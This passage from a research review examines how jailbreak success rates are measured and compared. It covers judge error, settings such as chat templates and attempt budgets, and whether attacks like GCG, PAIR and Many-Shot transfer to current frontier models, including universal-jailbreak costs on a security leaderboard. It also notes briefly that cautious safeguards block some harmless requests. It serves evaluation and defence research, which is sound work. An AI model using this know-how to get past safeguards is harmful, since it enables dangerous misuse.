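The paper's own judge, also called JailMeter, scored 97.27%, making nine mistakes in 330 responses. It divides a response into small pieces and extracts those relevant to the original request. Two further steps check whether the extract is relevant and concise, and the system revises it until the quality stops improving or the system reaches a limit. A final step judges only the extract, so fictional framing or code around the answer has less influence. The final step alone scored 87.88%, and extracting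 the relevant pieces once, without revision, scored 90.91%.

JailMeter's original 97.27% accuracy is impressive on a difficult set, but JailMeter must have scored lower in the September comparison, where JADES had the best score on every measure, including 95.2% accuracy on the same 330 responses. The most obvious difference is the judge model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and the later study used Qwen3.8-27B with more random sampling.

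The change for StrongREJECT was much larger. It was 80.9% accurate in the JailMeter paper, where it found only 25.7% of the real successes, and 93.0% accurate in the September study, which used the same scoring instructions with a different model. Although it missed most successful jailbreaks in the JailMeter paper, it reported nearly twice as many successes as the human judges did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A paper that reports "StrongREJECT scores" without naming the scoring model omits one of the most important settings.

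Trained classifiers can also mistake refusal language for safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that adding refusal phrases to harmful responses could make safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, label them harmless even though the harmful content hadn't changed. In one large training set they examined, every refusal was labelled harmless, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, partly reproducing keyword matching. Researchers who use such a classifier as a judge may miss successful attacks when the model apologises and then answers anyway.

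Benchmark inertia also affects the tests of judges. JailbreakQR's responses all come from models released in 2023, and JailMeter-Eva's come from a 2024 model. Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A current model may fail in different ways, perhaps by giving a long, well-written answer that leaves out the one dangerous detail. None of these studies shows how accurately any judge would score such an answer. Both datasets in the September comparison are entirely in English, so they are a poor guide to attacks that use other languages.

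### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Let $\pi$ be the true rate and $o$ the reported rate. The true-positive rate, $t$, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of failures that it accepts.

The judge's reported successes come from two places. Real successes make up a share $\pi$ of the responses, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of them. Failures make up the remaining $1-\pi$, and it accepts a fraction $f$ of those. Nguyen and colleagues give the total as

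$$o = t\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

Multiplying out the last term and collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives

$$o - f = \pi(t-f),$$

and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{o-f}{t-f}.$$

Park and colleagues' figures for keyword matching give $t = 0.868$ and $f = 0.532$. If a new attack scored 70% by keywords and the error rates stayed the same, its true success rate would be

$$\pi = \frac{0.70-0.532}{0.868-0.532} = 0.50.$$

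An attack that scored 60% would have a true rate of only 20%, compared with 50% for one that scored 70%. The correction turns a 10-point difference into a 30-point one because the formula divides by a small number, which also magnifies random error. If the 70% came from 35 successes on AdvBench-50, its 95% interval would run from about 55% to 82%, and the corrected interval from about 7% to 86%. The corrected interval should be even wider because Park and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate from only 62 responses.

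The correction is much more useful with a better judge. Applying GPT-4's error rates from the same 100 responses changes a reported success rate of 70% to about 80%. The estimate rises because, at high success rates, GPT-4 misses more successes than it wrongly accepts failures. A judge that is more accurate than keyword matching can therefore still understate an attack's success rate.

The formula fails if $t$ and $f$ are equal, because the judge then accepts successes and failures equally often and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. A more common problem is that the error rates change with the attack and the target. For example, in Park and colleagues' later experiments, the keyword judge gave one attack a success rate of 6% on JailbreakBench requests against Llama-2-13B. Applying the error rates from their 100 labelled responses gives an estimated true success rate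 of −140%. On their other additional set of requests, a score of 97% against Llama-3.1-8B becomes 130%.

These impossible answers arise because keyword matching makes few false positives on a model that refuses in stock phrases and many on one that rambles. Liu and colleagues' results put rough limits on the difference. With CodeChameleon on Vicuna, keyword matching must have wrongly accepted at least about 94% of the failures. With DeepInception on Llama 2, it can have accepted no more than 35% of them. No single correction could work for both, even though the judge and the 200 requests were the same.

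Attacks that try several times need a separate correction, because one false positive is enough to turn a failed request into a success. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of failed responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $K$ responses is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false-positive rate of 1%. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of reporting at least one success over 50 failed responses to the same request. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, since a judge that misclassifies one response may misclassify similar ones. The problem can be worse if the attack uses the judge to guide its search, because the search will tend to find responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

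Researchers can avoid relying on a judge's error rates from other studies by having people label a random sample of responses from each attack and target they test. The labels also give a direct estimate of the success rate. With labelled responses to 100 requests and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Scoring the remaining responses with an automatic judge can narrow that margin, by an amount that depends on how closely the judge agrees with the human labels.

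## Does keeping the old set-up make results comparable?

Comparability is the main argument for keeping the old set-up. If two papers report attacks on the same model with the same requests, a reader should be able to compare their success rates, however old the model and requests are.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that comparability should come first. They want academics to favour open models and well-documented methods over the newest commercial ones, and reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code. But they don't argue for old models in particular, and they concede that results can be hard to compare even when the model, dataset and attack are all the same.

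### One attack on one model

GCG on Llama-2-7B is a good test case because several papers report it. One of them, *Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024), compared seven attacks and measured how much their settings mattered.

| Paper | Requests | Judge | GCG success on Llama-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 56 |
| Chao and colleagues | JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | 3 |
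| Xu, Liu and Liu | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 2 |
| Beyer and colleagues | First 100 in HarmBench | Fine-tuned classifier | 91 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AdvBench-50 | Keywords, Qwen3-30B, classifier | 34, 18, 4 |

The success rates in the table run from 2% to 91%, and all of them could be accurate. Beyer and colleagues judged a response after each of 250 search steps and counted the request as a success if any response worked. Nguyen and colleagues judged only the response to the final suffix. The requests and judges differ too, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find that out.

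### Settings that papers often leave out

Beyer and colleagues started from a carefully checked version of GCG and varied its settings, testing it on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 HarmBench requests. Each change was a reasonable choice that another team might have made without mentioning it.

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict filter on suffixes, 16-bit weights | 77 |
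| Default chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85 |
| Suffix filter from the official GCG code | 78 |
| Suffixes may contain non-ASCII characters | 73 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 71 |
| No system prompt | 47 |

With a system prompt, the rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Some of this spread could be chance, since an 8-point difference between two rates on 100 requests isn't statistically significant. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is much too large to be chance. An 8-point improvement over someone else's published GCG result may therefore reflect only a different chat template.

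GCG's filter is meant to limit the attack to suffixes that a user could type. Beyer and colleagues found that the filter in widely used code, including HarmBench's, often lets through special tokens and other inputs that a user could not type. Teams that share a toolkit can therefore all make the same error.

Llama 2 begins each reply with a whitespace token. If the code mistakenly leaves this token out of the target text, GCG has to push the model towards an opening it would not naturally produce. GCG's success rate after 250 steps was 91% with the token and 63% without it. Removing the system prompt had only a slightly larger effect.

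Xu, Liu and Liu found that a system prompt can also make attacks less successful. Adding one with a safety reminder cut AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 28% to 0% and PAIR's from 16% to 0%. The papers that introduced the main attacks differed in whether they included such a prompt. The effect depends on the prompt's text, so it isn't enough for a paper to report whether it used a system prompt.

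Changing the chat template reversed which of two models looked safer. Under AutoDAN, Llama-3-8B looked safer than Llama-2-7B with the default templates (14% versus 28%) but more vulnerable with a plain "zero-shot" template (68% versus 46%).

Two papers that report results on the same list of requests, such as AdvBench, may have tested different requests, possibly with none in common. Many papers test only a small subset of the list, and Beyer and colleagues found that papers often document the choice of subset poorly.

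### The number of attempts

The response budget can matter more than any of these settings. Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance $p$ of success and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$. The chance of at least one success is 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, even though the individual attempts are no more effective.

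Real attempts often aren't independent. PAIR uses each refusal to write its next prompt, so its later attempts may have a better chance than its earlier ones. Repeating a prompt can also be useless under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. It should then give the same answer every time, so 90 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in this field.

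Requests also differ in difficulty, so applying the formula to the average chance of success overstates the effect of extra attempts. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts would succeed on about 60% of requests. If one request in 100 always worked and the rest never did, the average chance would still be 1%, but the success rate would stay at 1% however many attempts the attack had.

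Nguyen and colleagues tested how the number of responses allowed per request affects attack success on Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In their main comparison, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. Rewriting had up to 25 responses, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and succeeded on 64%. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request, which cut rewriting to a single search, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

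The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Rewriting also had one starting point instead of five, which limits the prompts it can explore. It makes extra calls to the target model to rewrite and check prompts, so equal numbers of responses don't mean equal computation. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, although a swing of 82 points on 50 requests is unlikely to be chance.

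DeepInception's improvement is easier to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If every response had an independent 32% chance of success, five responses per request would raise the success rate to about 85%. The actual rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others, though chance could explain part of the gap.

The same team's other follow-up experiment used no attack. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 AdvBench requests 100 times, unchanged, with their software's default amount of randomness. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. A manual check put it at about 42%, but the team describes this as an informal observation.

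The 50% is higher than the 30% that DeepInception, the best of the eight attacks, had achieved against Llama 2 with the same judge. The attacks had at most 25 responses per request, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how easily extra attempts can look like a better attack.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If all 50 requests were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would require only a 0.7% chance of success per attempt. A test with one response per request would then find no successes about 70% of the time.

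The right budget depends on the attacker. Beyer and colleagues point out that sending many weak prompts can take few resources, but a provider can more easily notice many very similar prompts. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. If both differ, the comparison often means little unless one attack is better in every respect.

A single success rate also doesn't show how much an attack improves with a larger query budget. In one of Xu, Liu and Liu's experiments, GCG's success rate rose from 4% to 30% when its budget increased from 150 to 600 queries, while PAIR showed no clear improvement between 20 and 100 queries.

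### When two success rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out general conditions for comparing success rates, using the analogy of a medical trial. If more patients survive for two years on a new treatment than survive for three years on the old one, this doesn't show that the new treatment is better. Both survival rates could be accurate, but they measure different things.

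In their account, an ASR estimates the probability that an attack meets a given definition of success, on a request drawn from a given population, under given conditions such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. A comparison of two ASRs is sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability.

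Many comparisons lack conceptual coherence because researchers use "attack success rate" for several different calculations. Suppose an attack has three prompt templates, and a team tries each of them once on four requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Template B | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
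| Template C | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |

Four of the 12 attempts succeed, which is 33%. The best single template succeeds on 50% of the requests, and an attacker who can try all three templates succeeds on 100%. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper used "Top-1" for the best single template, while another used it for success with any template.

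A 2023 comparison on Llama-2-13B reported success rates of 89% for the Generation Exploitation attack and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. It had 392 responses per request, eight for each of 49 settings, while GCG had one. A fairer test would also have judged responses to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG tried during its search.

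Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses for each request under each setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as sampling became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The improvement therefore came mostly from combining random sampling with many attempts.

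Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition as a baseline. A large 2024 study had compared 17 attacks with unmodified requests, but it allowed the attacks about 50 tries each and the unmodified requests only one. They sent the study's 160 requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study's best attack had scored 88% on that model and most had scored below 60%, though the two teams used different judges.

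The 83% exaggerates how unsafe Llama 2 is, because many of the requests weren't really harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 answered 31% of the list on the first try. But the easy requests also helped the attacks, so repetition is still a reasonable baseline for them.

Even when two models' underlying probabilities are comparable, their measured success rates may not be, because a judge's error rates can differ between the models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% for both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates average 46% and 60%.

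Beyer and colleagues found an apparent real case in OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment. The automatic judge rated o1's responses safe for about 88% of StrongREJECT requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for about 79%, a highly significant difference. Beyer and colleagues estimated these two figures from a chart. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant.

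Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that standardising the set-up is not enough to make results comparable. HarmBench, for example, fixes the length of responses. Its team had found that success rates fell as responses got longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless, so the judge's errors probably vary with length. Fixing the length makes these errors more consistent between papers but doesn't remove them.

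Few pairs of papers would fully meet both requirements, but a mismatch doesn't always ruin a comparison. If GCG had outperformed the other method with one response to the other's 392, the unequal budgets would have made the result more convincing.

### Reproducible results

Published success rates hold up fairly well when researchers repeat them under the original conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran each with its own paper's settings as far as possible. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average. They ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and overall the differences nearly cancelled out.

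The agreement may look slightly better than it is, because the agents got another chance to improve the code when a result was more than 10 points too low, but not when it was too high. Even so, the study is good evidence that published rates are not mostly noise.

The targets in these tests were all commercial models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so researchers don't always need a frozen open model to reproduce a result. Access to the original code may matter more. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues also had the agents work from the paper's text alone. The average success rate was 66.5% with only the text and 86.3% when the agents also had the authors' code. Fang and colleagues chose some of these attacks because the reproductions had exceeded the published results by the most, so the typical benefit of the code could be smaller.

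A reproduction can be close enough to confirm each paper's result but not close enough to rank the attacks. On AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as judge, the published scores were 94% for TAP, which searches through rewritten prompts, and 87% for EquaCode, which puts requests into a formal, code-like format. In the new runs, TAP scored 86% and EquaCode 96%, so their order reversed even though each score moved by less than 10 points.

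### Why the problems persist, and what a fixed set-up can control

Beyer and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how difficult and expensive the work is. Language model tests involve many more settings than earlier research on image classifiers did. Most papers report results at a single budget, usually the one that gives the highest success rate with the resources available. Reviewers and readers then can't tell how the attacks would compare at another budget.

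Beyer and colleagues also consider that a consistent measure of success may not be achievable, because language is ambiguous and no set of rules is likely to cover every borderline response. Researchers keep making their definitions of success stricter and more precise. Beyer and colleagues welcome this, but each improvement makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

A fixed set-up is still useful within a single experiment. If one team runs two attacks on the same copy of Llama 2, with the same requests, template, budget and judge, differences in those settings can't explain a difference in results. The judge's error rates can still differ between the attacks.

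Fixed weights also let a later team run an old attack alongside a new one under the same conditions. If the original team saved the model's responses, the later team can score them again with a new judge. Copying the success rate from the original paper takes much less work, but that number is only comparable if both teams used the same settings, and many papers don't give enough detail to check.

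## Do attacks developed on old open models work on current frontier systems?

A controlled experiment on Llama 2 can show which of two attacks works better on that model. Readers who care about current systems also need to know whether the attacks transfer to them.

Transfer can mean sending an input found on one model to another (the narrow sense) or rerunning the same method to produce new inputs for the new target (the loose sense). PAIR normally transfers in the loose sense, because it writes its prompts in response to the target's refusals. GCG needs gradients, which closed models don't expose, so it can reach those models only in the narrow sense.

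### The 2023 claim

The GCG paper made the transfer of attacks between models widely known. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna and related open models, then added the same suffixes to requests to commercial models. They counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, and reported success on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, about half of those to GPT-4 and 2% of those to Claude 2.

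Even in 2023, transfer depended heavily on which company had built the target model. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT conversations. If so, GPT-3.5 was unusually vulnerable to these suffixes, and the 87% success rate against it was not good evidence that suffixes from any open model would work on any closed one.

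Chao and colleagues measured lower success rates for GCG in 2024, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. As with their Llama 2 result, differences in the requests and judge probably explain some of the gap. OpenAI had also updated its models in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from weaker transfer.

In their November 2026 paper, He and Li still list GCG at 86% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they copied the number from Andriushchenko and colleagues rather than rerunning the attack. Their results for newer commercial models don't include GCG.

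### What can stop an attack from transferring

Safety training is the most obvious obstacle because developers can train new models to refuse published attacks. They probably did this with the persona attacks that Luo and Han tested.

Greater capability can also help models resist attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, because they have more opportunity to notice what a prompt is meant to do.

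But greater capability can also help the attacker. Vicuna can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once, so He and Li had to shorten their own attack and reduce two others to fit. Some attacks also use features that Vicuna lacks, so tests on Vicuna can't reveal weaknesses in those features.

Filters are a further obstacle. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five stages: screening the input, adding safety instructions to the system prompt, retraining the model, intervening while it generates text, and screening the output. On a commercial service with filters at both ends, the chance that an attack succeeds is

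$$P(\text{success}) = P(I)\,P(M \mid I)\,P(O \mid I, M),$$

where $I$ means that the prompt passes the input filter, $M$ that the model gives a harmful answer, and $O$ that the answer passes the output filter. If these probabilities are 40%, 90% and 20%, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time. An experiment on Vicuna estimates only the middle term, and for a different model.

Filters don't cover every topic. Anthropic describes separate classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and lists harms they aren't designed to prevent. AdvBench mixes many topics, so some of its requests may fall outside a system's strongest safeguards.

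Providers can also monitor accounts over time and suspend them. An attack that needs hundreds of attempts may work well in an experiment but be impractical for someone who loses their account after 20. Outsiders can't easily study these suspensions, and neither of the two main 2026 tests described below measured their effect.

### The same attacks on eight models

He and Li provide the most useful comparison of old and new targets because they ran the same four published attacks on both: PAIR and three static attacks (NINJA, Many-Shot and PANDAS), which send prompts prepared in advance. The table gives success rates on AdvBench-50, as judged by GPT-4. The last column shows results for the version of their own attack that did best overall.

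| Target | PAIR (%) | NINJA (%) | Many-Shot (%) | PANDAS (%) | He and Li's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 70 | 42 | 74 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | 76 | 86 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 54 | 58 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

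PAIR and NINJA worked on the small open models and almost never on the others. Many-Shot and PANDAS failed completely on GPT-4o, from 2024, but succeeded on more than half the requests to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A target's age therefore does not reliably predict whether these two attacks will work.

An attack's rank on Vicuna doesn't reliably predict its rank on frontier models either. On AdvBench-50, PANDAS and Many-Shot were the best two published attacks on Vicuna, and also on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on 80 HarmBench requests, PAIR was the best of the four on Vicuna, with a 98% success rate. Its rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 34%, compared with 71% for Many-Shot.

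PAIR scored near zero in the table, but it succeeded on 65% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 30% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The HarmBench classifier's broader definition of success may explain part of the difference. The type of request also matters, because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, He and Li also report PAIR's success rate on all 400 of HarmBench's text requests (41%) and on the 300 that don't involve copyright (27%). The number of successes on the other 100 must therefore be about

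$$0.41 \times 400 - 0.27 \times 300 = 164 - 81 = 83.$$

PAIR got GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to reproduce copyrighted text about 83% of the time, and this accounted for half of its successes on HarmBench. Its success rate on the remaining requests was 27%, so PAIR does partly transfer, but results on AdvBench-50 alone would have suggested that it doesn't.

However, He and Li limited PAIR to 15 prompts per request to keep its resource use closer to that of the other attacks. They report a similar pattern when they tested some of the models with PAIR's original, larger budget.

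### The follow-up on GPT-5.6 Sol

He and Li ran their main tests in May 2026, then repeated them on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosing their attack to the model providers. All four published attacks failed on all 50 AdvBench requests, according to both GPT-4 and Llama Guard. With only 50 requests, their true success rates could be as high as 7%.

The zero success rates alone aren't evidence of progress, because GPT-4 had also found no successes for these attacks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The HarmBench requests are more informative, because PAIR's success rate on them fell from 30% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

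In the HarmBench tests, the Many-Shot and PANDAS attacks failed because OpenAI's API filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The error messages referred to OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology policies. Their zero success rates are accurate for the system as deployed, but they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol itself would have refused.

Researchers need to know which part of a system stopped an attack if they want to explain the result or predict how a change to the provider's filters would affect it, though someone choosing a system may not care. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a new safety index, separates API refusals from model refusals.

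The team's own attack weakened but still partly worked. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version in the table succeeded on 38% of AdvBench-50, down from 86% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rate fell from 86% to 36% with Llama Guard as the judge, and from 73% to 41% on HarmBench. The 38% figure is 19 successes on 50 requests, which gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 53%, so the fall is too large to be chance.

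The improvement is harder to explain. OpenAI may have trained the new model or its filters against this particular attack after the disclosure, or the improvement may be more general. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also a coding model, so the two models are not simply successive versions of the same product.

The other version of the attack succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 of 50 cases with GPT-4 as the judge and in 25 with Llama Guard, so whether it transferred at all depends on the judge.

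### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The AI Security Leaderboard, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, tests old jailbreak techniques on current systems. Timm and colleagues took the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and usually rewrote them because they expected providers to have patched exact copies of well-known prompts. This gave them 67 building blocks and more than 100 million possible combinations.

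The tests covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer. All the models were commercial systems accessed through their providers' APIs, so the tests included any filters the providers had installed there.

The 360 requests were also new, and were divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated many of them, much as an uncensored Vicuna had generated AdvBench, but this time outside experts reviewed half of the list.

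Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising combinations on 24 more, and used all 72 only for those that passed both rounds.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
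|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues think the strongest systems did well because their developers had spent more than a year improving several layers of safeguards. Newer versions weren't always safer. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so.

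### What the cost figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, the total cost of testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what a single attacker would spend before finding it:

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R.$$

$\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. The attacker tries each combination on $K_1 = 8$ requests, and the share $\bar{s}$ that look promising go on to a full test on $K = 103$ requests. The fraction is the number of combinations the attacker should expect to go through, where $|V|$ is the number tested and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both stages. $R$ raises the estimate if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

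Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the first stage, one in 50 passes both, and $R$ is 1.5. The attacker then makes an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ attempts per combination, and the expected cost is

$$\$0.02 \times 17.5 \times 50 \times 1.5 \approx \$26.$$

By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The widely quoted claim that both models were jailbroken for under $300 is true of the averages but not of this estimate for Gemini.

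FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates the results. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and neither includes the cost of suspended accounts, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions and found that the ranking stayed the same, with Grok 4.5 always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

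They estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak this way for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. Under the formula, testing more combinations without finding a universal jailbreak would have raised this minimum. Because the minimum is the same for both models, it doesn't show which is safer.

### How much the zeros show

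Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations suggests, with 95% confidence, that they make up less than about 0.3% of all combinations. That still allows for up to about 300,000 among the 100 million possible combinations, so the result shows only that an untrained attacker is unlikely to find one quickly.

The judge could also have hidden some. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failures but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied equally to every attack, a reported success rate of 75% would correspond to a true rate of

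$$\frac{0.75 - 0.023}{0.764 - 0.023} \approx 0.98.$$

An attack would then need to work on nearly every request to count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even a perfect attack would score only 67% and wouldn't count. The error rates can't be that uniform, since Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems.

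Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The 600 responses included 100 randomly chosen from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, and after a second review, the human labellers found no real jailbreaks in either set.

Strong safeguards can also block legitimate users. According to the US think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes stop harmless requests. The leaderboard tests only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often safeguards block harmless ones.

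The leaderboard's biggest limitation is that it excludes every method that adapts its prompts to the target's responses or internals, including GCG. Timm and colleagues left these methods out because they are too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. The leaderboard therefore doesn't test the kind of transfer that the GCG paper reported.

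The published results also date from July 2026, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What seems to predict transfer

Xu and colleagues point out that most existing evaluations don't test whether attacks transfer between models, so there is little direct evidence about what predicts transfer. The leaderboard provides some indirect evidence.

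Attacks can transfer well between vulnerable systems from different companies. Of 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations must have worked on both, although not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 500 worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on one current system is therefore useful evidence about some others, but not all.

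The target's general weakness also seems to matter more than how an attacker chooses the combinations. Timm and colleagues compared random and expert combinations across the two vulnerable models and five domains, and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. The expert did much better overall, but mostly where random combinations also did well. Some techniques raised the success rate for both models in every domain, while others helped in some cases and hurt in others.

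Attacks may also be more likely to transfer between models in the same family. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Evidently, providers don't always patch well-known prompts, though they may usually do so.

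In September 2026, a guest on a CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, also described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. The episode's summary doesn't name the models or give a success rate, so we can't tell from it how common such transfer is. But a few successes are enough to disprove the claim that it no longer happens, and an attacker who can easily search for jailbreaks on an open model may only need a few.

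### Two opposite errors

Results on old models can lead readers to overestimate how well an attack works today. On Vicuna, the two versions of He and Li's attack succeeded on 100% and 98% of AdvBench-50, so they seemed about equally effective. When the team ran both in the same chat format on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the version that had scored 100% fell to 18%, while the other still reached 90%. A paper that tested only Vicuna could have recommended the version that works far less well on the newer model.

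A system is not necessarily safe just because old attacks fail on it. The four published attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on the judge, while the public jailbreak succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The two tests used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Similarly, Golchin and Wetter's reworded requests worked on models that had refused almost all the originals.

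Even results from the leaderboard's much newer attacks can be falsely reassuring. Those attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but according to CNAS, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found one in April 2026 after six hours of red-teaming. The institute also developed a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

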